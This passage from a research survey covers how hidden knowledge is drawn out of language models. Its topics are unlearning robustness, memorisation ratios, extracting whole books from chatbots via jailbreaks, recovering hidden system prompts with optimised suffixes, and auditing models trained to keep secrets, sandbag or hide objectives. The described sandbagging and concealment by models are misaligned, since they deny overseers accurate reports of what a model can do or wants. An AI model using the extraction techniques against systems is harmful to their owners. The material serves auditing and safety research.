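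The inner step finds the vector that makes the forgotten answer most likely, and the outer step changes the weights to make that answer unlikely even with the vector present. They report that this improved unlearning by more than 53.5% and made the models more resistant to their suffixes. It also reduced knowledge of neighbouring topics, by up to 11.6% according to the abstract.

### Storing knowledge so that it can be switched off

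A developer can avoid needing an inhibitor by planning for removal before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) proposes a design called NULLs, which divides the neurons in some of the model's layers into two groups. The shared neurons are active for all text. The others are called *sinks*, and each source, such as a book or an encyclopedia article, uses its own small selection of them.

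The program makes the selection by feeding the source's name into a random number generator. It then multiplies the layer's activations $\mathbf{h}$ by a mask $\mathbf{m}$ that is one for the shared neurons and the source's sinks, and zero for all other sinks:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}\odot\mathbf{m}(\text{source})$$

One model was trained on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of those sinks. Two articles would have one or two sinks in common on average.

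Training sorts facts into the sinks without labels. A fact that appears in only one article updates both the shared neurons and that article's sinks. But every other article also updates the shared neurons, which disturbs what they have learned, while the sinks change much less often. The model therefore learns the fact in the sinks first. After that, little training signal remains to store it in the shared neurons, which mostly keep what many articles have in common.

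To remove an article, the developer stops using its sinks. The researchers tested this with the *truth ratio*, which divides the probability of the correct answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones, after adjusting for length. A value above 1 counts as recall. Switching off an article's sinks reduced the ratio to almost zero for most facts found only in that article, while facts found in several articles were largely unaffected. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

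The Harry Potter test used a one-billion-parameter model trained on web text and the seven books, with a set of sinks reserved for the books. As a control, Ghosal and colleagues trained an equivalent model on the web text alone. With the book sinks turned off, the NULLs model matched the control in its loss on the books, its answers to questions about them, and its adversarial compression ratio, measured using prompts found by GCG. The match held after fine-tuning on part of the books, whereas the same fine-tuning undid NPO on a standard model within ten steps.

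Matching the control under attack is much better evidence of removal than a low score, because the control shows how a model behaves under the same attack when its developer has filtered the books out of the training data. A model that matches the control may still know something about the books, since the web text may mention the characters and the model can infer some facts from related ones.

In these tests, the researchers switched to the sinks of the most similar other source and left the weights unchanged, so someone with the weights and the book's mask could switch the knowledge back on. A developer can prevent that by setting the sink weights to zero, but this would also affect any other sources that use the same neurons. The developer also has to decide before training what counts as a source. If the sources are publishers, for instance, there is no simple way to remove one person's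 details from all of them. The largest model tested had one billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Predicting recovery without an attack

Running several attacks on every unlearned model is expensive, and a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. Peleg and colleagues therefore looked for signs of remaining knowledge in the hidden states. Their method, *activation fragmentation*, compares a question with an anonymised version of it. "Which school does Harry Potter attend?" might become "Which school does Alex Ryden attend?" The model reads both, and the program subtracts one hidden state from the other:

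$$\Delta\mathbf{v}_i = \mathbf{h}(q_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{h}\big(a_i^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the original question and the $a_i^{(k)}$ are its $K$ anonymised versions. The subtraction should cancel the grammar the questions share and leave what the model associates with the name. The researchers expect these differences to point in the same direction across many questions if the model contains information about the subject, and to scatter if it doesn't.

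One measure of scatter divides the questions into ten batches, finds the average direction of each, and computes the mean squared distance between those directions:

$$D = 2 - 2\bar c$$

where $\bar c$ is their average cosine similarity. If the directions nearly agree, with $\bar c = 0.9$, the scatter is 0.2. If $\bar c = 0.1$, it is 1.8. Another measure is an entropy. If $p_j$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the $j$-th of a set of perpendicular directions, then

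$$S_2 = -\log_2\sum_j p_j^2$$

The entropy is 0 if all the vectors lie along one direction and 2 if they are spread evenly over four.

The first test compared questions about Harry Potter with questions about TOFU's invented authors, which none of the ten models had seen. All nine measures separated the two sets. The best one gave a gap of 21.5 standard deviations, but the researchers had chosen the layer where each measure separated the sets most clearly. At a fixed layer, four-fifths of the way through the model, the same measure gave a gap of 1.65 standard deviations. In a separate check of the batch size, it gave 0.49, which was not statistically significant.

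The choice of questions may also explain part of the separation. The Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, so the program keeps replacing the same few names, whereas the TOFU questions were a random sample covering many authors, so it replaces a different name in nearly every case. That alone could scatter the differences, even in a model that knew all the authors well. A fairer comparison would use questions about many real authors or about a single invented one.

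Only the second test matters for elicitation. The researchers planned 54 conditions, combining three models, three subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare) and six versions of each model, one unmodified and five unlearned. They tried four attacks. The first put worked examples in the prompt, and the second was GCG. The third, *activation steering*, adds a vector to the hidden states to reactivate the subject. The fourth, *membership inference*, tests whether the model still treats the forgotten text differently from other text.

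The correlations between scatter and recovery cover the 44 or 45 unlearned runs with complete data. Only 26 or 27 runs met the researchers' standard for successful unlearning, which required the model to lose its knowledge of the subject and keep most of its other knowledge. The table gives one of the significant correlations for each attack. A positive number means more scatter went with more recovery.

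| Attack | Measure of scatter | Rank correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Distance between batch directions | −0.51 |
| GCG | Entropy of the original hidden states | +0.45 |
| Activation steering | Entropy of the differences | +0.48 |
| Membership inference | None significant | – |

More scatter therefore went with less recovery from examples in the prompt but more recovery from GCG and steering. Peleg and colleagues suggest that examples work only if the model still has one coherent direction for the subject, while GCG and steering can exploit many directions. They say they haven't tested this. The rows also use different measures, which may explain part of the contrast.

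The direction of the correlation isn't consistent even within GCG. When the researchers examined each layer separately, the strongest correlation with GCG recovery was −0.85, near the end of the model, whereas the correlation in the table is positive. But the −0.85 comes from only 11 runs and is the most extreme value found across many layers and measures.

The GCG scores are very rough. Each run used five questions, so its success rate could only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Even if GCG worked on 45% of questions, it would fail on all five about 5% of the time. The researchers picked the questions with the shortest answers because the search converges fastest on them, but short answers are also the easiest for a suffix to force. On Llama 3, GCG recovered nothing after any of the unlearning methods, although gradient ascent had left some of the scatter measures almost unchanged. Either the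 knowledge was still there and GCG missed it, or the scatter measures don't show how much knowledge a prompt can recover.

The researchers present fragmentation as a screening step before an attack. It needs only a few runs of the model per question, so it could help an auditor choose which models to examine first. It can't yet replace the attack, because the same reading can mean more recovery or less depending on which attack follows.

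## Can they extract memorised text and hidden instructions?

The exact wording of a long passage is much harder to guess than a single fact. In the usual test of memorisation, a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and checks whether it continues with the other 50 exactly. But a developer can make a model fail this test with a small change, such as an instruction not to recite, while the text stays in the weights. Searching for a better prompt can get around such changes. However, a long enough prompt can make the model output the text even if it never memorised it, as in GCG's exact-string tests.

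### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, deal with this difficulty by measuring the prompt's length. They look for the shortest prompt that makes a model output a text exactly when it always picks the most likely next token. If $y$ is the text and $x^*$ is that prompt, the *adversarial compression ratio* (ACR) is

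$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where the bars stand for the number of tokens. If a 20-token prompt produces a passage of 100 tokens, the ratio is 5. If the model needs a 20-token prompt to produce 10 tokens, the ratio is 0.5.

Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text as memorised if the ratio of its length to the prompt's length, in tokens, is above 1. A prompt shorter than the text can't contain all of it token by token, so the model must supply the rest. For a 100-token text, a ratio of 5 means the prompt has room for at most 20 of those tokens. With a ratio of 0.5, the prompt has room for the whole text twice, so getting the model to output the text is almost no evidence of memorisation.

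Their program, MiniPrompt, runs GCG at different prompt lengths, with the text as the target. It starts with five random tokens. When the search succeeds, the program tries one token fewer, and when it fails, five more. Suppose a text has 12 tokens, and the search fails with a prompt of 5 tokens, succeeds with 10, 9 and 8, and fails with 7. The program then stops and reports a ratio of $12/8 = 1.5$.

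A seven-token prompt may still exist, since GCG tests only a tiny share of the possible prompts. The true ratio could therefore be higher than the reported one, but not lower. The model may have memorised the text even if the search finds no shorter prompt.

To check the measure, the researchers used Pythia models, whose training data is public. Of 100 famous quotes, 47 had a ratio above 1 on the model with 1.4 billion parameters. None of the 100 random token strings did, nor did any sentences from Associated Press articles published after the model was trained. Replacing GCG with a random search gave the same pattern, so the result isn't specific to GCG.

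When the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase the quotes, the share with a ratio above 1 fell from 47% to 11%. They take this drop as a sign that the test measures exact wording. But few of the paraphrases can have been in the training data, so some of the 11% are probably false positives, unless those paraphrases kept most of the original words.

The ratio can reveal text that a model withholds. When the researchers told Llama-2-7B-Chat not to give famous quotes, it refused, but a new search still found short prompts that produced them. The average ratios for five quotes were 4.74 and 6.54, one with the instruction and one without, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which. Both are far above 1, but they aren't comparable with the Pythia results because the prompt also contained the request for a quote, which wasn't counted in the prompt's length.

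Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. Nearly as much text from the books had a ratio above 1 as before unlearning. In a separate test, they searched for prompts that would make the model begin its response affirmatively, without using the true answers in the search. With these prompts, the original model answered 57% of Harry Potter questions correctly and the unlearned model answered 50%, so unlearning had made little difference to what the attack could recover. To and Le's experiments with suffixes had no such figure for the original model.

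A low ratio doesn't show that a text was never in the training data. *Obliviate* (2025) presents a method for stopping a model from reproducing chosen passages while preserving its understanding of them. It warns that such treatment may make tests like this one less able to show which texts a developer used.

### Is a ratio above 1 enough?

The threshold compares token counts, but a prompt token can carry much more information than a token of ordinary text. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each freely chosen prompt token can hold about 15 bits. English is fairly predictable, so the model might need only 5 bits for each token of a 23-token sentence, or 115 bits in total, which eight prompt tokens could hold. In principle, a perfect search could reach a ratio of almost 3 for a sentence the model had never seen. Real models don't decode prompts that efficiently, which may be why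 the news sentences never passed.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a sentence that did pass. On Llama 2 13B, the search found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. The basketball player Jalen Brunson made the remark during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training. A well-known line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which the model probably had seen, reached only 1.21.

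The prompt for Brunson's remark contained many of the remark's own words, and nothing in GCG prevents this. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for each of the $o$ target tokens that the prompt reuses:

$$\frac{|y|}{|x^*| + \lambda o}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a single reused token would lower the ratio for Brunson's remark to $23/23 = 1$, so the remark would no longer count as memorised. The ratio for Gretzky's line wouldn't change, because its prompt reused none of the words. They haven't tested the penalty more widely.

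The counterexample is weaker than it appears because Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule for success. The original definition requires the model to output the exact text, but they required only that the geometric mean of the target tokens' probabilities be at least 0.9. A 23-token text can meet the relaxed rule even if the model has only a 9% chance of producing it in full ($0.9^{23} \approx 0.09$).

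They relaxed the rule because the original program was unreliable when they ran it. In 11 of the 16 runs it marked as successful, the model didn't produce the target when it generated text normally. The search stops as soon as the target tokens become the most likely ones, even by a tiny margin, so a small rounding difference can change the output. Cooper and colleagues don't claim that this error affected the published results.

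A ratio of 5 would still be hard to explain without memorisation, but a ratio just above 1 is weak evidence. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold for each text, based on how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it, and far fewer texts then count as memorised. Another option is to compare the ratio with that of a model that never saw the text, as Ghosal and colleagues did for the Harry Potter books.

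### Comparing with text the model hasn't seen

Cooper and colleagues make such comparisons the basis of a general test. A researcher collects $N$ control passages that resemble the suspected training text but that the model can't have seen, such as new articles from the same website. The researcher then scores every passage in the same way, for example by the probability that the model continues it correctly. For a suspected passage $s$, the test computes

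$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

If two of 99 controls score at least as high as the suspected passage, the result is $(2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03$. If the researcher claims memorisation only when the result is 0.03 or less, at most 3% of unseen passages will be wrongly classed as memorised, provided the controls are a fair match.

A model can correctly continue a passage for a few tokens without having memorised it. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and of 5,000 newer ones. The model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages for ten tokens, but the test's false-positive rate was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The longer continuations gave fewer successes, but nearly all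 of them were evidence of memorisation.

The same method shows when a prompt supplies the answer. When the researchers asked the model to repeat a passage, it reproduced 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the new ones. Copying explains both results, so neither is evidence of memorisation.

A model can also memorise text that no practical number of attempts would extract. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B by comparing popular books with later books by the same writers. They removed older text that the later books quoted, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a recent Hunger Games novel. They counted a 50-token passage from a popular book as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any remaining passage in the later book.

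By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But the probability threshold was about $10^{-21}$. Producing a passage that unlikely, with 95% confidence, takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book could be extracted in 100,000 attempts. The 68.5% also depends on a single later book being a good match, and the method doesn't give an error rate for individual books.

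### Whole books from commercial chatbots

Most of these experiments need access to token probabilities, which commercial chatbots often don't provide. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT using repetitive prompts unrelated to the text. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), Nasr's team counted only outputs that matched at least 50 consecutive tokens in a large collection of likely training data. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

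Ahmed and colleagues went further and tried to extract whole books. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue it exactly. If a model's reply was close enough to the original, they repeatedly asked it to go on, without supplying any more of the book. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, they needed a Best-of-N jailbreak to get started.

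To measure the result, they looked for matching runs of words in the same order. They joined runs separated by small gaps, dropped short ones, and kept only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The share of the book recovered is then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{matching words in the passages kept}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

The table gives the best run for each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers the requests to continue.

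| Model | Jailbreak used | Book recovered (%) | Longest passage (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8 | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8 | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3 | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0 | 821 | $1.37 |

These passages are strong evidence of memorisation. The jailbreak only changed the instruction's wording, so it couldn't have supplied thousands of words of the novel. A GCG search for a compression ratio, by contrast, uses the full text as its target.

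The results are much weaker evidence of which model memorised the most. Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and warn against ranking the models by these figures. GPT-4.1's total is low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text from the books they tested.

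Harry Potter was unusually easy to extract. Researchers recovered nearly all of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including two still in copyright in the United States, but most of their runs on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less of the text.

The control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had been trained. None of the models continued its opening closely enough for the test to proceed. But the same thing happened with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in a collection of pirated books that developers have often used for training. An early failure therefore doesn't show that a book was absent from the training data.

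Models also wrote passages that reproduced a book's characters and plot but not its wording. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* kept the characters and setting of the opening scene, but none of it matched the book's text closely enough to count as extracted. A reader who knew the story only vaguely might have mistaken it for the original.

### Does unusual prompting matter in court?

Copyright cases have made it important to distinguish storing a text from producing it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats memorisation as a property of the model, which gives certain sequences unusually high probability, and extraction as a matter of what the model outputs.

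According to Ahmed and colleagues, two US judges ruled in 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, that training on books can be fair use, within limits. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs lacked compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Germany, where a court found that both the outputs and the memorised text inside the model can infringe copyright. OpenAI was appealing as of January 2026.

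How someone obtained a text may affect such a case. A company can argue that ordinary users don't scramble their instructions thousands of times or spend $120 to get a novel they could buy for much less. Ahmed and colleagues accept that adversarial use may matter legally, but point out that two of their four models needed no jailbreak. Even if using a jailbreak matters legally, it doesn't weaken the evidence that the model memorised the text, provided the jailbreak didn't supply that text.

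### Recovering a hidden system prompt

A system prompt is easier for a model to reproduce than a book, because the model only has to copy it. But someone outside the company doesn't know the text and so can't use it as the target of a search.

Zhu and colleagues customised AutoDAN's objective to extract system prompts and report that it succeeded. They say earlier work on adversarial attacks had not addressed this task, although people had already extracted system prompts with hand-written jailbreaks.

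Wang and Qi get around the missing target by training a suffix on system prompts they already know. They took 170 prompts from a public collection and used 80% of them to search for one suffix that would make the model repeat any of them. The target for each training prompt was the prompt itself. An additional instruction told the model never to reveal its instructions. They then tested the suffix on the remaining 34 or so prompts. The search hadn't used these, so the suffix couldn't contain the hidden text, as with POPS.

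They compared each recovered prompt with the real one using two scores from 0 to 1, token overlap and similarity as strings of characters. "Most likely" means the model always picked the most likely token, and "random" means it used its normal random sampling.

| Search objective | Overlap, most likely | Similarity, most likely | Overlap, random | Similarity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA's weighted loss | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
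| GCG's standard loss | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The weighted loss did better on token overlap, but the last column shows almost no difference. With about 34 test prompts, small gaps could easily be due to chance.

As with ROUGE, high overlap doesn't guarantee that the meaning is right. If the real prompt is "Always answer in French. Never mention prices." and the recovered version is "Never answer in French. Always mention prices.", every word matches but both instructions are reversed. String similarity would be lower because it accounts for order, but still fairly high. For short instructions, checking each rule separately is safer.

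Shared wording can also inflate the scores. Many prompts in the public collection begin by asking the model to act as a character or expert, so a suffix could raise the overlap by making the model produce that stock opening. As a control, researchers could run the same suffix with a different system prompt and compare the reply with the original prompt, which would show how much of the overlap comes from common phrases.

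An outsider who extracts a hidden prompt usually can't compare it with the original. They can try several unrelated extraction prompts and see whether the replies agree, ideally in separate conversations so that the model can't repeat an earlier answer. Agreement is good evidence when it covers unusual details rather than lines a model could easily guess, such as "You are a helpful assistant." They can also give the recovered prompt to the same model, if it is available without the hidden one, and see whether it behaves like the original chatbot. This can expose missing rules, but it can't confirm the exact wording because different prompts can lead to the same behavior.

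Two online games, Tensor Trust and Gandalf, have collected many human attempts at a simpler version of the task. In Gandalf, the player tries to get a password from a model told to protect it, then enters it to reach a harder level. Unless the player made a lucky guess, a correct entry shows that the model leaked the password, even if only through hints or a coded spelling.

In Tensor Trust, players write instructions to defend their own accounts and attack other players'. The model is supposed to say "access granted" only to someone who enters the right code. An attacker can win either by extracting the code or by tricking the model into saying the phrase without it. Only the first recovers hidden information, so the game's overall success rate would overstate how often players extracted a secret.

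## Can they expose a secret that a model was trained to keep?

In a game such as Gandalf, the password is part of the model's input, so an attack only has to make the model copy it. A secret learned in training exists only in the weights, and an outsider may not know there is anything to look for. Researchers have mostly studied such secrets by training models to hold secrets they chose, so they can check every guess.

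### Three models with known secrets

Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds of secret-keeping model. Their secret-word model, Taboo, is a version of Gemma 2 9B that plays a guessing game. They trained it on 300 conversations that give hints about one word, such as "gold", without ever using it, so the model had to infer the word from the hints. Another 150 examples show the model refusing when someone demands the word.

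The user-gender model is also based on Gemma 2 9B. It was trained on 500 questions that people ask about themselves, with answers that always assume the user is a woman or, in a second version, a man. When a user asks how much iron to take each day, for example, the answer is 18 mg in the female version's data and 8 mg in the male version's. In another 150 training examples, the model replies that it can't tell the user's gender.

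The third model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question followed by a Base64-encoded instruction, such as "write the answer as a telegram". It learned from about 43,000 examples of following the hidden instruction and 5,000 of keeping it secret.

A model that denies having a secret may have failed to learn it. The researchers therefore gave each model a task that it could do well only by using the secret. They asked the first model for hints about any word, asked the user-gender model 400 two-option questions, such as which sex chromosomes the user has, and gave the third model 20 encoded instructions that it hadn't seen in training. All three did much better than the models they were based on, and about as well as those models did when the prompt stated the secret.

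### The auditing game

In an *auditing game*, an auditor tries to find out what a model is hiding, and the organisers know the answer. Cywiński and colleagues used a smaller model as the auditor. They told it what kind of secret to look for, showed it one exchange with the secret-keeper and the output of an elicitation technique, and asked it to guess the secret. For the encoded instruction, they chose an auditor that can't decode Base64, because one that could wouldn't have needed an elicitation technique.

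The table covers the harder half of the game, in which the exchange starts with an adversarial prompt that demands the secret. The word and gender columns show the percentage of the auditor's single guesses that were right. For the instruction, the auditor made five guesses, and GPT-4 rated how close each was in meaning to the real one. The instruction column gives the average of the best ratings, so even uninformed guesses earn some points.

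| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the adversarial prompt only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| The same, plus many-shot prompting | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Plus prefill | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Plus sampling of the user's turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| Plus logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder, feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
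| Plus sparse autoencoder, related tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |

Adversarial prompts alone revealed almost nothing, and the auditor scored 50.5% on gender, about the same as guessing. The researchers expected this because they had trained the models to refuse similar prompts. When such a prompt fails on a real model, the developer may also have trained that model to refuse similar prompts.

Prefill and sampling the user's turn did best by a wide margin. Sampling the user's turn means having the model continue a half-written message from the user, such as one where the user is about to guess the secret. Cywiński and colleagues took this technique from Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The reasoning is that training ties secrecy to the assistant's role, so the model may not keep the secret when it writes as someone else. Prefill keeps the assistant's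 role but supplies the opening words of the reply, where a refusal would normally begin.

Of the two high scores, the gender result is better evidence of a secret in the weights. The encoded instruction is in the prompt, so the model only has to decode it, which the original Llama could already do to some extent. A forced opening could make almost any model name a gender, but the results average the male and female versions, so a model that always said "female" would score 50%.

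No technique recovered the secret word often. The researchers attribute this to the training, which strongly suppressed that English word. Combining prefill with a request for the word in another language raised the success rate notably, as expected from mismatched generalisation.

Asking for a hint worked far better than any of these attacks. From one ordinary hint, the auditor guessed the word 42.1% of the time. The hints give the answer away, which is also a weakness of the test. The researchers acknowledge that a person or a capable model could probably uncover the secrets through conversation, which makes it hard to show that anyone needs the special techniques.

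### Reading the secret from hidden states

An auditor with the weights can also look for the secret inside the model. The *logit lens* takes the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_l$ at a middle layer $l$ and converts it into token probabilities as though it came from the last layer:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{h}_l)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final state into a score for each vocabulary token, and "norm" is the rescaling step just before it. A secret word can have a high probability at a middle layer even if later layers suppress it. The auditor receives the most probable tokens.

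A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks a hidden state into features, only a few of which are active at once. Cywiński and colleagues ranked each feature $f$ by its average activation $\bar a_f$ on the chosen tokens and by its density $d_f$, which measures how often it is active in text generally:

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f\cdot\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

A feature with an average activation of 2 and a density of 1% scores about 9.2. A feature with an average activation of 6 and a density of 50% scores about 4.2, because it is active in much other text. The auditor receives either written descriptions of the top features or the tokens most closely related to them.

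These methods worked well when the model was giving hints. The logit lens raised the auditor's accuracy on the secret word from 42.1% to 84.0%, and tokens from the sparse autoencoder raised it to 84.7%. As a control, the researchers extracted the same kinds of information from the original Gemma model. Accuracy fell to 19.4% with the logit lens and 8.9% with the autoencoder tokens, so the gain must have come from what the secret-keeping model had learned.

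The methods were much less useful when the prompt demanded the word. A model can refuse a demand without retrieving the secret, so its hidden states may contain little trace of it. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which uses 20 versions of the secret-word model, requests a hint and reads the hidden state at the marker that opens the reply, because the model commits to its hinting strategy there. A refusal may involve no such strategy. But silence alone isn't evidence that the secret is missing from the hidden states, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out about models trained to refuse more strictly.

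Results like these also depend on how the researchers trained the model to keep the secret. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the models only on the small sets of examples about the secret word and the user's gender. This left a bias in the models' hidden states that made the internal methods unrealistically effective on the secret word. They later added ten times as much unrelated conversation. In an earlier study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found both black-box and internal methods effective on a first version of the secret-word model.

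### A test without artificial secrets

All three secrets come from a single round of fine-tuning on modest models, and secrets that arise in ordinary training may be harder to extract. Politically censored models provide a more natural test. Casademunt and colleagues assembled 90 questions on 12 sensitive topics and more than 1,500 facts that a truthful answer might mention. They had an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer each question 20 times, then kept the facts that appeared in at least three answers and passed a check by another model.

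Three methods worked best on two Qwen3 models:

- *Few-shot prompting* puts 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive one.
- *Plain-text completion* removes the chat markers and has the model continue a document that contrasts a censored system with an unbiased one.
- *Honesty fine-tuning* trains the model on examples of honest answers and confessions that have nothing to do with the censored topics.

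With ten replies per question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts before honesty fine-tuning and 73% after it. The training examples didn't mention the topics, so the model must already have held the additional facts.

Sampling the user's turn, the best technique in the auditing game, made the Qwen models less honest than they were when asked directly. The larger model usually finished the user's message and then wrote a censored answer to it, while the smaller one tended to stop early. Many-shot prompting had barely helped in the auditing game, but the closely related few-shot method was among the best on the Qwen models. So an auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret a model has can't rely on the technique that worked best in an earlier test.

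The honest examples in the few-shot prompts may not matter much, because random conversations unrelated to truthfulness also made the models more honest. Filling the context with earlier exchanges may weaken the censorship by itself. Few-shot prompting and plain-text completion also worked on three larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, whose honesty scores had been below 30 out of 100. No technique eliminated false answers.

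An auditor usually has no list of correct facts to check a model's answers against, but Casademunt and colleagues found that the censored model can help detect its own false answers. They showed the model one of its answers as if another model had written it and asked whether the answer was false. Its judgements were almost as accurate as those of GPT-4.1-mini.

### Models that hide abilities

A model can also conceal what it can do, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test, which is known as *sandbagging*. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created an artificial version of this. They trained a strong model on two kinds of example:

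$$D = \{(x,\ \text{weak answer})\}\ \cup\ \{(\text{password}+x+\text{password},\ \text{strong answer})\}$$

Here $x$ is a problem, and the weak answers come from a much less capable model. The resulting *password-locked model* solves problems well only when the password is present. The researchers can confirm the ability with the password, then test whether other methods can recover it without the password.

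Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good solution often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. The researchers consider their models poorly suited to testing jailbreak prompts because they made no special effort to make the models resist such prompts.

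In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested prompting on a harder problem. One team trained five models, including two sandbaggers, and a second team had to identify the sandbaggers. One, Cedar, imitated a weaker Llama model unless a string of reserved tokens came first. The other, Oak, did badly on computer-security exercises unless its tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of four. To mislead the auditors, the first team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

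In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours prompting the models, reading transcripts and testing hidden states for signs of deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly. That model was Oak, which they suspected because prompting raised its score on the security exercises by eight percentage points. They also accused all three honest models, and were wrongly confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

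In the second phase, the auditors could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. They ran out of time to use the method fully. Later analysis showed that training on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Such training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

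### Hidden behaviors and automated auditors

Some secrets are tendencies, such as a political bias, rather than facts or abilities. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report that three of four human teams found a hidden objective that Marks and colleagues had trained into a model. Sheshadri and Ewart's group wanted a test that others could repeat without recruiting people, so they trained 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to confess it.

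The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten predictions about each model and succeeded if any of them matched. This rule is generous because the agent can use some of its guesses on common faults such as flattery. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Giving it prefill, user-turn sampling or plain-text completion did not raise the rate (34.5–35.0%). When a second model wrote many varied prompts for each technique, the rate rose to 51.6% with prefill, 53.2% with user-turn sampling and 58.0% with plain-text completion. The techniques were useful, but the agent had been using them badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never tried it.

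In one case, the hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model. When the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated staff from different companies. The agent then identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained less strongly against confessing.

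Internal methods helped less than the best prompting methods. The internal methods included the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which introduced them, also tested them on Cywiński and colleagues' three secret-keeping models. Adding a vector meant to increase honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the models confessed to faults they didn't have.

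How the models had learned their behavior mattered more than the choice of tool. Plain-text completion exposed more than 80% of the models trained on documents describing the behavior, perhaps because completing text resembled their training. Other models had trained on conversations that demonstrated the behavior, followed by the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on those models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

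### Would an optimised suffix do better?

None of these studies lists an optimised suffix among its techniques. Taylor and colleagues barred the use of gradients in their first phase, which ruled out GCG. The closest test is in Sam, Robey and colleagues' *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025). They wrote 500 system prompts, each containing a password and a piece of confidential information that the model should give only to users who supply the password. The table shows how often, in per cent, models revealed the password or the confidential information to users who hadn't supplied the password. The template is a fixed, hand-written jailbreak.

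| Model | Direct request | Template | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.6 | 49.4 | 15.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36.6 | 77.6 | 53.4 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.6 | 85.0 | 7.8 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | 59.6 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
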